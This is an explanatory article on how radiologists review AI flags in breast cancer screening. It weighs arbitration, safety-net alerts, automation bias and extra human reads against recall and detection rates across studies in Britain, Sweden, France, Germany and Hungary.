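When a radiologist reviews AI-flagged mammograms, the screening programme recalls a woman only if the radiologist also finds hers suspicious. The radiologist dismisses false alarms, but also some of the cancers that the software caught. How many of each the radiologist dismisses depends on whether the radiologist and the software make the same mistakes, and on how an alert changes the way the radiologist reads the image.

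### The arithmetic of a human filter

Let S₁ and F₁ be the software's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and S₂ and F₂ the radiologist's. If the two make their errors independently, the combination has:

sensitivity = S₁ × S₂

false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

The radiologist's review lowers both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, since each is multiplied by a factor below 1. In the example of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, the software flagged 54 women with cancer and 994 without. A radiologist with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity would keep about 46 of the cancers and 99 of the false alarms. The PPV would rise from 5% to 32%, and the programme would avoid about 110 false recalls for each cancer the radiologist dismissed.

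Independent errors are unlikely, because a faint cancer is hard for anyone to see and a harmless calcification can fool both the software and the radiologist. Shared errors add a term to each formula:

sensitivity = S₁ × S₂ + c₁

false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂ + c₀

c₁ is the share of cancers that both flag, minus the share expected if their errors were independent, and c₀ is the same quantity for women without cancer. In the example, c₁ makes little difference, because the programme keeps between 45 and 51 cancers whatever its value. But c₀ can change the number of false recalls from 0, if the two never wrongly flag the same images, to 994, if they always do.

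In a comparison described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the AI and the radiologists each had a false-positive rate of 10%, but only 13% of their false positives coincided. Both were therefore wrong about the same 1.3% of examinations if the 13% is a share of one side's false positives, or 2.3% if it is a share of both sides' combined. If their errors were unrelated, the overlap would have been 1%. These figures suggest that radiologists filtering the AI's alerts would still remove at least three-quarters of its false alarms.

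Software can also score examinations after human readers have decided to recall the women. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, from 2021, software scored 2,257 such examinations. At a very low cutoff, it would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%.

All these formulas treat S₂ and F₂ as fixed. In practice, the radiologist usually sees the alert, and a radiologist who accepts every alert has an S₂ and F₂ of 100% and filters out nothing. The additional reads in GEMINI raise the same problem.

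### Arbitration with AI at two London centres

When AI replaces one of two readers, a flag from either the AI or the remaining reader can usually send the case to arbitration. This raises the number of suspected cancers and false alarms before arbitration, which then reduces both.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured both steps on old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They excluded the 8.7% of women whose images the AI could not process, for instance because of implants. They used the two original readers' recall decisions in the human arm and replaced the second reader with Google's software in the AI arm. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. They could see the previous mammogram, if there was one, and, in the AI arm, the boxes the software had drawn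 around suspicious areas.

The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round three years later. The table gives the share of each group that at least one reader wanted to recall and the share still recalled after arbitration.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
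| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Arbitration filtered out false alarms well. The AI arm had lower specificity than the human arm before arbitration and matched it afterwards. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and the recall rates were 3.9% and 4.2% of women. Both differences could be due to chance, but the study established that the AI arm was not worse by more than the study's margin of five percentage points.

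Arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent ability to find cancers early. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the interval and next-round cancers and the human arm 51. Afterwards, the counts were 31 and 21.

The pairs overruled 93 correct AI recalls: 13 cancers found at the original screen, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. They also overruled 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 AI recalls of women without cancer. Based on the sensitivities that Warren and colleagues report, the software had flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers. The pairs overruled 80 of those flags, or about 76%, which is about the same rate as for the false alarms. They kept most of the cancers that the original readers had found, but they apparently could not tell which AI flags were true among the harder cases.

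Misplaced marks account for part of this. Experts had recorded the cancer's true location for 84 of the 93 overruled cases. In 36 of them, none of the AI's boxes was in the right place, so a reader who saw no cancer inside the boxes was right about those boxes. The tests after a recall might still have found the cancer elsewhere in the breast. In another 20 cases, the AI had marked both the cancer and something harmless. Only 24 cases had a correct mark and no others. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one correctly and missed another. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all the women with cancer.

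Readers may also have dismissed the AI's flags because of previous mammograms. A mark that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, and the software did not compare images over time. Previous images were available for 75.3% of the overruled cancers, against 50.5% of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. Readers said these images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cancers that had them, not much above the 60.0% for all arbitrated cases that had them, so the evidence that comparison caused the wrong dismissals is weak. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable when previous images existed, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications.

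The pairs were not necessarily wrong to dismiss so many flags. If they could not tell true flags from false ones, keeping the 93 cancers would also have meant keeping the 2,307 false recalls, or about 25 per cancer. That is close to the American average of 22 and far above the Norwegian figure of 4.5. Counting only the 48 cases in which the AI correctly marked at least one cancer, the ratio rises to 48 false recalls per cancer. Many programmes would reject that ratio, particularly as some of the next-round cancers might have been just as treatable three years later.

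The extra arbitrations took time. Centre 1 arbitrated only when the readers disagreed, and its arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. Centre 2 already arbitrated every proposed recall, so its arbitrations rose by only 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the researchers estimated that reading time fell by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. Those percentages appear to leave the original arbitrations out of the starting total. With them included, the saving is about a third at both centres, and a little less once two humans read the mammograms that the AI could not process. The AI arm would take longer only if an arbitration took more than 18 times as long as a reading at centre 1, or 40 times at centre 2.

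A public research award paid for the study, but several authors worked for Google, which also trained the readers. Only one reader had used AI before. The readers' decisions did not affect any patients, so a reader who dismissed a flag had no reason to fear a lawsuit.

### A consensus meeting in live screening

Radiologists in a live Swedish trial also overruled the AI's flags more often than a colleague's. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues analysed 54,991 women in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every woman's mammograms, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion.

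| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 28.3 |

The PPV of recall was 22% for women whom only the AI had flagged and 3.4% for women whom only one radiologist had flagged. This comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage, because a meeting that recalls only the AI's most convincing flags will find cancer in many of the women it recalls. The last column, calculated from the trial's counts, avoids that problem. Cases flagged by the AI and one radiologist yielded about seven times as many cancers as cases flagged by two radiologists, yet the meeting recalled a smaller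 share of them. The meeting never tested the women it dismissed, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

On these figures, the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI, both when it flagged a case and when it didn't. They dismissed flags that were more likely to be cancer, and they were not much reassured when the AI did not flag a case that two colleagues found suspicious. Recalling fewer of the 360 women flagged by two radiologists would have avoided many false positives at the risk of missing some of nine cancers. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports the researchers' caution that the AI's flags may have rested on subtler signs, so distrust of the software may not be why the radiologists dismissed them.

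### Correcting a colleague and correcting a machine

An experiment can separate distrust of AI from the quality of its marks by concealing who made the first reading. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, did this in Strasbourg with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. Each saw a first reader's marks, drawn as plain boxes, and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. At random, the marks came from an AI system or from one of five other radiologists, and the second reader either knew the source or did not. There was no arbitration, so the second reader's decision was final.

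The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers, about 84%. At that setting, the AI's specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the humans. The second readers overruled many of the extra false alarms, but not all of them.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reading | Sensitivity, final | Specificity, first reading | Specificity, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
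| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The second reader mostly removed false alarms when the first reader was an AI, but mostly found missed cancers when the first reader was human. Having many false marks to clear may leave the second reader less attention for what the first reader missed, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

Sossavi and colleagues found that, after accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI, mostly because second readers corrected the AI's false positives. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first, compared with 13.6% when they did not.

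The researchers interpret this as healthy scepticism towards AI, but the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly and none that a radiologist had marked. In six of the 13 cases, they had not been told whether the mark came from the AI or a radiologist, so prejudice against AI cannot explain those dismissals. Most of the lesions were small or faint.

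Recalls still rose. When the results are reweighted to a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer, the AI-first readings would have led to 208 recalls per 1,000 screens and the human-first readings to 168. Both figures are unrealistically high, since England recalls about 40 per 1,000. The readers had no previous mammograms to compare, and the high proportion of cancers probably made them more suspicious than usual. The difference between the two arms is more trustworthy than either figure. One author worked for the company that makes the AI, though the result is unfavorable to its product. At a higher threshold, the software would have given the second readers fewer false alarms to clear but would also have flagged fewer cancers.

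### A safety net that waits for the reader's decision

Germany's PRAIM study tested software that shows its alert only after the radiologist has decided. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. As usual in Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus conference discussed any case that either found suspicious. Radiologists could choose to use a viewer with AI from Vara, whose software the Norwegian researchers also tested. The AI labelled just over half the examinations "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had given it a very high suspicion score, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject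 the alert.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 had scores high enough to trigger the safety net. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 541 of these women were recalled after the consensus conference. Doctors found cancer in 204.

Recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer 38% of the time, roughly twice the rate for all recalls in the AI group. They found 204 cancers and produced 337 false positives, fewer than two for each cancer. At least 9% of the alerts shown concerned a woman with cancer, a high yield for mammograms that a radiologist had just passed as normal. The threshold helps to explain this yield, since only 1.5% of examinations scored high enough to trigger an alert.

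Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in writing that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, because the alert went to one reader at a time and the other reader could have sent some of the same women to the conference. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The alerts also slowed reading. The median time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither an alert nor a "normal" label.

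Radiologists overruled the "normal" label as well. They sent 8,032 examinations with that label to the conference, which recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 94 false positives for each cancer, so accepting the label more often would have spared far more women a false-positive recall than rejecting more safety-net alerts.

Over the whole study, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which in some women would never have caused harm. Its detection rate was 1.4 per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without. The detection rate for invasive cancer was also higher with AI, at 5.2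 per 1,000 compared with 4.8, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These rates depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because radiologists could see the AI's "normal" label before choosing whether to read an examination with AI. Some read the examinations labelled normal in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it worked better in consensus conferences. This moved women with cancer into the comparison group. The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis to give the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it, given the radiologists and the label.

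The AI group had the higher raw recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, but the adjustment reversed that difference. The researchers tested their method by simulation and with a placebo comparison, in which the apparent effect of AI on detection almost vanished, as it should. Even so, the finding that recalls did not rise is less certain than it would be from a randomised trial. Some of the authors were Vara employees.

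### When readers defer too much

In all these breast-screening studies, radiologists dismissed many of the AI's flags. Experiments on automation bias seem to show the opposite. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the best known of them in detail, a 2023 German study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

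When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch was surprised that experience protected readers so little. But the suggestions didn't come from a real AI. They were all correct at first and then wrong 30% of the time, a pattern designed to lead readers into mistakes.

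False alarms alone can have a similar effect on inexperienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a 2025 experiment in which nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI marks, but only 7 of 30 with false marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

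Experienced readers may be more easily misled when the software misses a cancer than when it raises a false alarm. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten British screening readers to judge 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. For 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. For 14 women without cancer whom the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what automation bias would predict.

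Part of the explanation may be that the AI displayed its scores and marked anything that scored 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it without AI, but only two did so with AI. The low scores may have reassured readers more than the marks alarmed them. The fixed order of the two rounds could also be a cause, because readers who had become less willing to recall patients by the second round would have shown the same lower sensitivity and higher specificity.

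Eye-tracking supports the idea that readers searched less. When the AI had missed the cancer, their eyes rested on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47. The difference is small, but Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding no such change when the AI was right.

These results suggest that readers defer too much to the AI when they see its verdict before forming their own, when they lack experience, and when it raises no alert, since they then have nothing to check. They seem to defer too little when a colleague's opinion conflicts with the AI's, when the sign is faint, and when most of the alerts they have seen were false. This pattern also fits arbitration, where the group meets because someone has raised a suspicion and its job is to find reasons for dropping it.

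Radiologists' deference to AI can change as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs at an American health system. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year and 12% by the second.

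That fall could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the software or that they had stopped checking it. If 30% of the alerts were false in both years, radiologists were accepting 18 of every 30 false alarms by the second year. If only 12% were false in either year, they had been dismissing real clots in the first. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is closer to the truth, because they compared the AI with the radiologists' reports and had no independent diagnosis. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, but it would be an insensitive measure of either kind of error. Radiologists also varied widely, with some rejecting half of the alerts and others almost none.

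### Helping readers to judge an alert

PRAIM's safety net asks readers to decide before they see the AI's opinion, but this precaution may not be enough to protect them from wrong advice. In an Italian simulation, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* reports that readers followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of these cases when they saw it before making their own decision, and were swayed by it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards.

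Both figures fell to about 17% when readers had heatmaps showing which parts of the image influenced the AI. But the readers always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may have contributed. Explanations also have a mixed record. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier experiment in which explaining a biased model's output did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy.

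Another remedy is to tell radiologists how reliable each AI result is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, describes a system that classes mammograms as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. In a reader study presented in December 2026, average sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% elsewhere in the article), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and PPV did not change significantly.

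If that result holds up, the system would help readers find cancers without adding many false recalls, but it would not reduce the false recalls they already make. The study was small, and without AI only 66% of the women its readers judged negative were free of cancer, so a large share of the women in the study must have had it. In ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, the "uncertain" zone could be much larger or smaller.

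Some evidence from outside breast screening supports showing readers the model's confidence. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study of radiology readers using a large language model (software that generates text). The odds of a reader handling the advice well were 3.8 times higher when the model was confident, and expertise doubled the odds. Showing confidence helps only if the model is right more often when it is more confident.

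Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, having the software compare previous images, and giving readers feedback on what the AI predicted and which women turned out to have cancer. They did not test whether any of these would change readers' decisions. Localisation would probably have to improve first, because a confidence value on a misplaced box would not have helped with the 36 cancers that the AI marked in the wrong place.

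AuntMinnie quotes Taib and colleagues as urging manufacturers to prioritize avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark but may stop looking when the software marks nothing. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, because readers took 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none. For any given model, a threshold that misses fewer cancers also produces more marks, so meeting both requests would require software that ranks images better.

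## What does an extra human read of AI-flagged cases find, and what does it cost?

An additional read happens after the initial decision, whereas PRAIM's safety net interrupts a radiologist who is still deciding. Two people read the mammogram as usual and a third settles any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's result. If they recall the woman, the AI's result doesn't affect that decision. If they pass her mammogram as normal but the AI has flagged it, one or more senior readers look again, with the software's marks on the image, and can still recall her.

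### What the design measures

The additional read happens after the routine decision is final, so every cancer it finds is one that double reading missed at that screen. In PRAIM, the other reader might have caught some of the cancers anyway.

The design also needs far fewer women than a trial with two groups, because each woman acts as her own comparison. If routine screening finds 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women and the extra read finds one more, a randomised trial would need about 155,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the extra-read design, about 11,000 women can be enough.

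A study that re-reads only the mammograms flagged by the software cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of an extra read. To do that, it would also need to re-read a sample of unflagged mammograms. An extra read can only add detected cancers and recalls, so the cancer detection rate is almost guaranteed to rise. The useful result is the number of reviews and false-positive recalls per extra cancer detected.

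### Eleven cancers from 1,345 reviews

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, which used a commercial system called Mia in Aberdeen's screening service between February and October 2023. The results cover 10,889 women. An IT fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI, but their recall and cancer detection rates were almost the same as those of the women included, so the loss probably did not bias the results. The AI's rules excluded a further 1,260 women.

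Routine double reading found 106 cancers. The software flagged 1,345 examinations (12.4%) that the readers had passed as normal. Panels of two or three senior readers reviewed these and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. That is one cancer for every 122 reviews and four false-positive recalls for each cancer. The reviews increased recalls by 11.3%. The PPV of the extra recalls was 20%, close to the 21.9% for routine recalls at the same centre. With only 11 cancers, the true number of reviews per cancer could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 245.

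A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If each review lasted the midpoint of its time band, the reviews took about 12 hours in total, or a little over an hour per cancer. Each panel had two or three readers, so their combined time was 24 to 35 hours, or two to three hours per cancer. De Vries and colleagues put the extra workload at 6%, but they count each review as one reading by one person. If an ordinary read takes 45 to 59 seconds, the panels added 7% to 13% to the reading time of double reading.

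The panels dismissed 1,290 cases. In 53.6% of them, the readers saw no notable change since the previous mammogram. In 30.2%, the marked area had benign features, and in 7.0% the software had marked calcium in a blood vessel. The readers attributed 2.6% to scars and other changes from earlier surgery, and dismissed 1.6% because earlier tests had found no cancer at the same spot. In 2.4%, they saw no lesion.

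Software that compared each mammogram with the previous one might therefore have saved the panels up to about 690 reviews, half the total. It might also have dismissed some slow-growing cancers, which can change little in three years.

Nobody yet knows how many cancers the Aberdeen panels dismissed. In Warren and colleagues' London study, pairs of readers overruled about three-quarters of the AI's correct flags on cancers that were found later. The Aberdeen panels may have done better, because they were instructed to recall women for subtle changes as well as for clearly suspicious ones.

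Four of the women with these 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, which means that one of the first two readers had wanted to recall them. A second arbitration without AI might have found some of these four cancers, so the 11 detections can't all be credited to the software.

### The price of one extra cancer

A programme can add reviews and recalls together by expressing both in false-positive recalls, as in the decision rule for thresholds. In Aberdeen, each extra cancer found took 122 reviews and four false-positive recalls. If a review is a twentieth as burdensome as a recall, the reviews are equivalent to about six recalls, and the total is about ten. At the Canadian prices used earlier, a reading costs over a third as much as the tests after a recall, which raises the total to about 48. A programme that considers finding one cancer worth 30 false-positive recalls would accept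 the extra reviews if the total were ten, but not if it were 48.

The threshold also affects how much extra work the reviews create. Mia's manufacturer supplies several preset thresholds. GEMINI used four of them and ran its live reviews at the second-strictest. Any examination flagged at a stricter setting is also flagged at a looser one, so the researchers could work out what would have happened at the strictest setting.

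| Setting | Reviews | Recalls | Cancers | Reviews per cancer | False-positive recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 896 | 45 | 10 | 90 | 3.5 |
| Looser (used live) | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 | 4.0 |
| Difference | 449 | 10 | 1 | 449 | 9 |

Finding the eleventh cancer took an extra 449 reviews and nine false-positive recalls, although the two settings have similar averages. If a review counts as a twentieth of a recall, this is equivalent to about 31 false-positive recalls, three times the average. A programme willing to accept 30 false-positive recalls to find one cancer would have little reason to prefer either setting. The comparison depends on a single woman, though, and in another sample the extra 449 reviews might have found no cancers or three.

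### Saving time on the mammograms nobody suspects

GEMINI also simulated a way to recover the extra reading time. In "triage negatives", the AI replaces the second reader whenever neither the first reader nor the AI flags the mammogram for recall. The simulation used a lower threshold for this step than for the additional reads.

On its own, this triage would have cut human readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, while still detecting all 106 cancers. Recalls fall because second readers sometimes suspect cancer when neither the first reader nor the AI does, and in Aberdeen none of the women recalled for that reason had cancer. If the triage and the additional reads had been combined, the triage would have avoided about 59 recalls and the additional reads would have added 55. Overall, recalls would have fallen by 0.8% and the cancer detection rate would have risen by 10.4%.

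The combination would have saved 31% of readings with one reviewer per flagged case, 25% with two and 19% with three. The headline figure is 31%, but GEMINI used two or three reviewers, so 19% to 25% is closer to what it tested. Using the stricter setting for the additional reads, or a stricter one for the triage, would have saved slightly more reading and avoided more recalls, but missed one or two of the extra cancers.

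The live results for the additional read should also apply to this combination. Any examination flagged at the higher threshold is also flagged at the lower one, so two people would still have read it before the panel saw it.

The triage results are less certain. The simulation used opinions from readers who expected a human colleague to read every mammogram after them. A first reader who knows that the AI will be the only other check on most normal mammograms might recall more women to be safe, or might rely on the AI and search less carefully. Either would change the savings. The triage lost none of 106 cancers, but the true loss could still be nearly 3%, and the count leaves out interval cancers.

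### Earlier results from Hungary and a German comparison

Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe a live test of additional reads that preceded GEMINI and used an earlier version of Mia at four Hungarian sites. In the first pilot, in 2021, one senior radiologist reviewed the flagged cases from one site. In an extended pilot, three radiologists reviewed every flagged case and one of them made the final decision. Routine use began in July 2022, with one radiologist per flagged case and a higher threshold, because the sites could not handle as many reviews.

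In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested a related arrangement in Germany with another system, Transpara. The cases it flagged went to the usual consensus conference, where the radiologists could see the AI's results.

| Deployment | Women screened | Extra cases reviewed | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Reviews per cancer | False-positive recalls per cancer |
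|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, first pilot | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 | 66 | 0 |
| Hungary, extended pilot | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 | 0.7 |
| Hungary, routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 | 3.4 |
| Aberdeen | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 | 4.0 |
| Germany | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 | 86 | 13.9 |

The two Hungarian pilots overlap, so the Hungarian total is 24 extra cancers, not 30. Routine double reading there already found about 14 cancers per 1,000 women, possibly because screening had just resumed after the pandemic, so there may also have been more cancers for the extra read to find.

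The number of reviews per cancer varies less than twofold across the table, but the number of false-positive recalls varies far more. The German conference recalled 17% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, compared with 4% in Aberdeen, although the German software flagged fewer women. The reviewers' willingness to recall therefore affects the number of false-positive recalls as much as the software's threshold does. In Hungary, false-positive recalls became more common when one radiologist replaced three. A radiologist working alone may be more reluctant to dismiss a flag, but the threshold and the period changed too.

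The Hungarian data support Aberdeen's figures for the extra reviews and recalls that a looser threshold requires. Ng and colleagues compared the settings they used with a stricter one. Across the extended pilot and routine use, their settings found three more cancers than the stricter one would have, but required 1,479 more reviews and 32 more recalls. That is 493 reviews and about ten false-positive recalls per additional cancer, close to Aberdeen's 449 and nine. In routine use, the stricter setting would have found 10 of the 11 cancers with 457 reviews instead of 1,186.

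A programme also needs enough experienced reviewers. In routine use in Hungary, the share of examinations that went to arbitration or an extra review rose from 3.3% to 10.8%. This is a steeper rise than Blum and colleagues estimated for the Swiss programme, where sending every flag to the consensus conference would at least double the conference's work.

### Predicting the yield from interval cancers

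A programme can estimate what additional reads would find by running the software on old mammograms and counting the interval cancers it flags. The ARIES study did this with 306,839 British mammograms (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*). The software flagged 152 of 379 interval cancers, and the unweighted average across the three centres was 41.2%. From this, the researchers projected that additional reads would find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women.

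Oberije and colleagues based that projection on results from services that had run the software on old images and then used it live. In Aberdeen, the software had flagged 34.1% of interval cancers in old images and later found 1.0 extra cancer per 1,000 women. Scaling that result up to 41.2% gives 1.2. The Hungarian results, scaled in the same way, give between 1.2 and 2.7, so the conversion is imprecise. The projection cannot be a count of the flagged interval cancers, which came to only 0.5 per 1,000 women. Even all the interval cancers in the data amount to 1.2 per 1,000, though the true rate is probably higher because follow-up was incomplete for the later years.

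It also assumes that reviewers elsewhere would accept the same share of correct flags as the Aberdeen panels did. If they accepted half that share, the yield would be about 0.6 per 1,000. Oberije and colleagues acknowledge that human readers may miss a cancer even when the AI flags it.

Reviewers often have good reason to dismiss a flag on an interval cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 such cancers. The AI marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11, and on review radiologists judged 19 of the 46 to be truly negative. In Subelack, Morant and colleagues' *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), 82 of 119 Swiss interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram. Marks may be even less reliable in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy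 clips. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports ten interval cancers with raised AI scores in this group, and the AI had marked only three of them in the right place.

Some estimates leave out the human reviewer. Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, ran software on mammograms from an Istanbul programme and concluded that it could have brought forward the diagnosis of 24 women by an average of 30 months. Their estimate counts every flag on an earlier mammogram as a diagnosis, although no reader reviewed the flags. News reports can make the same mistake. Digital Health reported in *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* that the AI detected 25% of interval cancers, but in Warren and colleagues' linked study, readers working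 with the AI recalled only 8.8% of women with such cancers after arbitration.

### Would the extra cancers have caused harm?

Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would never have noticed them. Finding one is overdiagnosis, which exposes her to treatment she did not need. An additional read could be especially prone to overdiagnosis, because two readers have already found the most obvious cancers.

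The Aberdeen results only partly support this objection. Seven of the 11 extra cancers were invasive. Six of these were grade 2 and one was grade 3, the grade with the most abnormal cells and usually the fastest growth. The other four were ductal carcinoma in situ, three of them high-grade. In situ cancers made up 36% of the extra cancers and 22% of those found routinely, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the difference is real. The University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes most of the extra cancers as "invasive and high grade", but only four of the 11 were high-grade, and only one of those was invasive.

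The German results give more reason for concern. Nine of the ten cancers found only by the AI were invasive, and all nine were Luminal-A-like, a type that responds to hormones, lacks the growth-promoting protein HER2 and divides slowly. Of the other 90 invasive cancers in the study, 50 were of this type. If the nine were a random selection of all the invasive cancers, the chance that all nine would be Luminal-A-like would be under 1%. The software also missed 13 cancers that the human readers found, including four triple-negative cancers, which are often aggressive. Lehnen and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, but a slow-growing cancer can still spread eventually, and finding it early may allow a smaller operation.

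Follow-up can distinguish these possibilities better than tumour grades. If the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within a few years, the interval cancer rate should fall. If they would otherwise have been found at the next screening round, fewer cancers should be found in that round. If neither happens, many of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

GEMINI's three-year follow-up, not yet available, will be too small to settle whether the extra read reduces interval cancers. The Aberdeen group would have about 33 interval cancers at a rate of about three per 1,000 women, which is roughly the rate in Warren and colleagues' London data. Even if all 11 extra cancers would otherwise have become interval cancers, the number would fall only to 22, about as large a drop as chance alone could produce. GEMINI also has no control group. *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000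 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) reports that the Swedish MASAI trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but MASAI used the AI to decide how many people read each mammogram.

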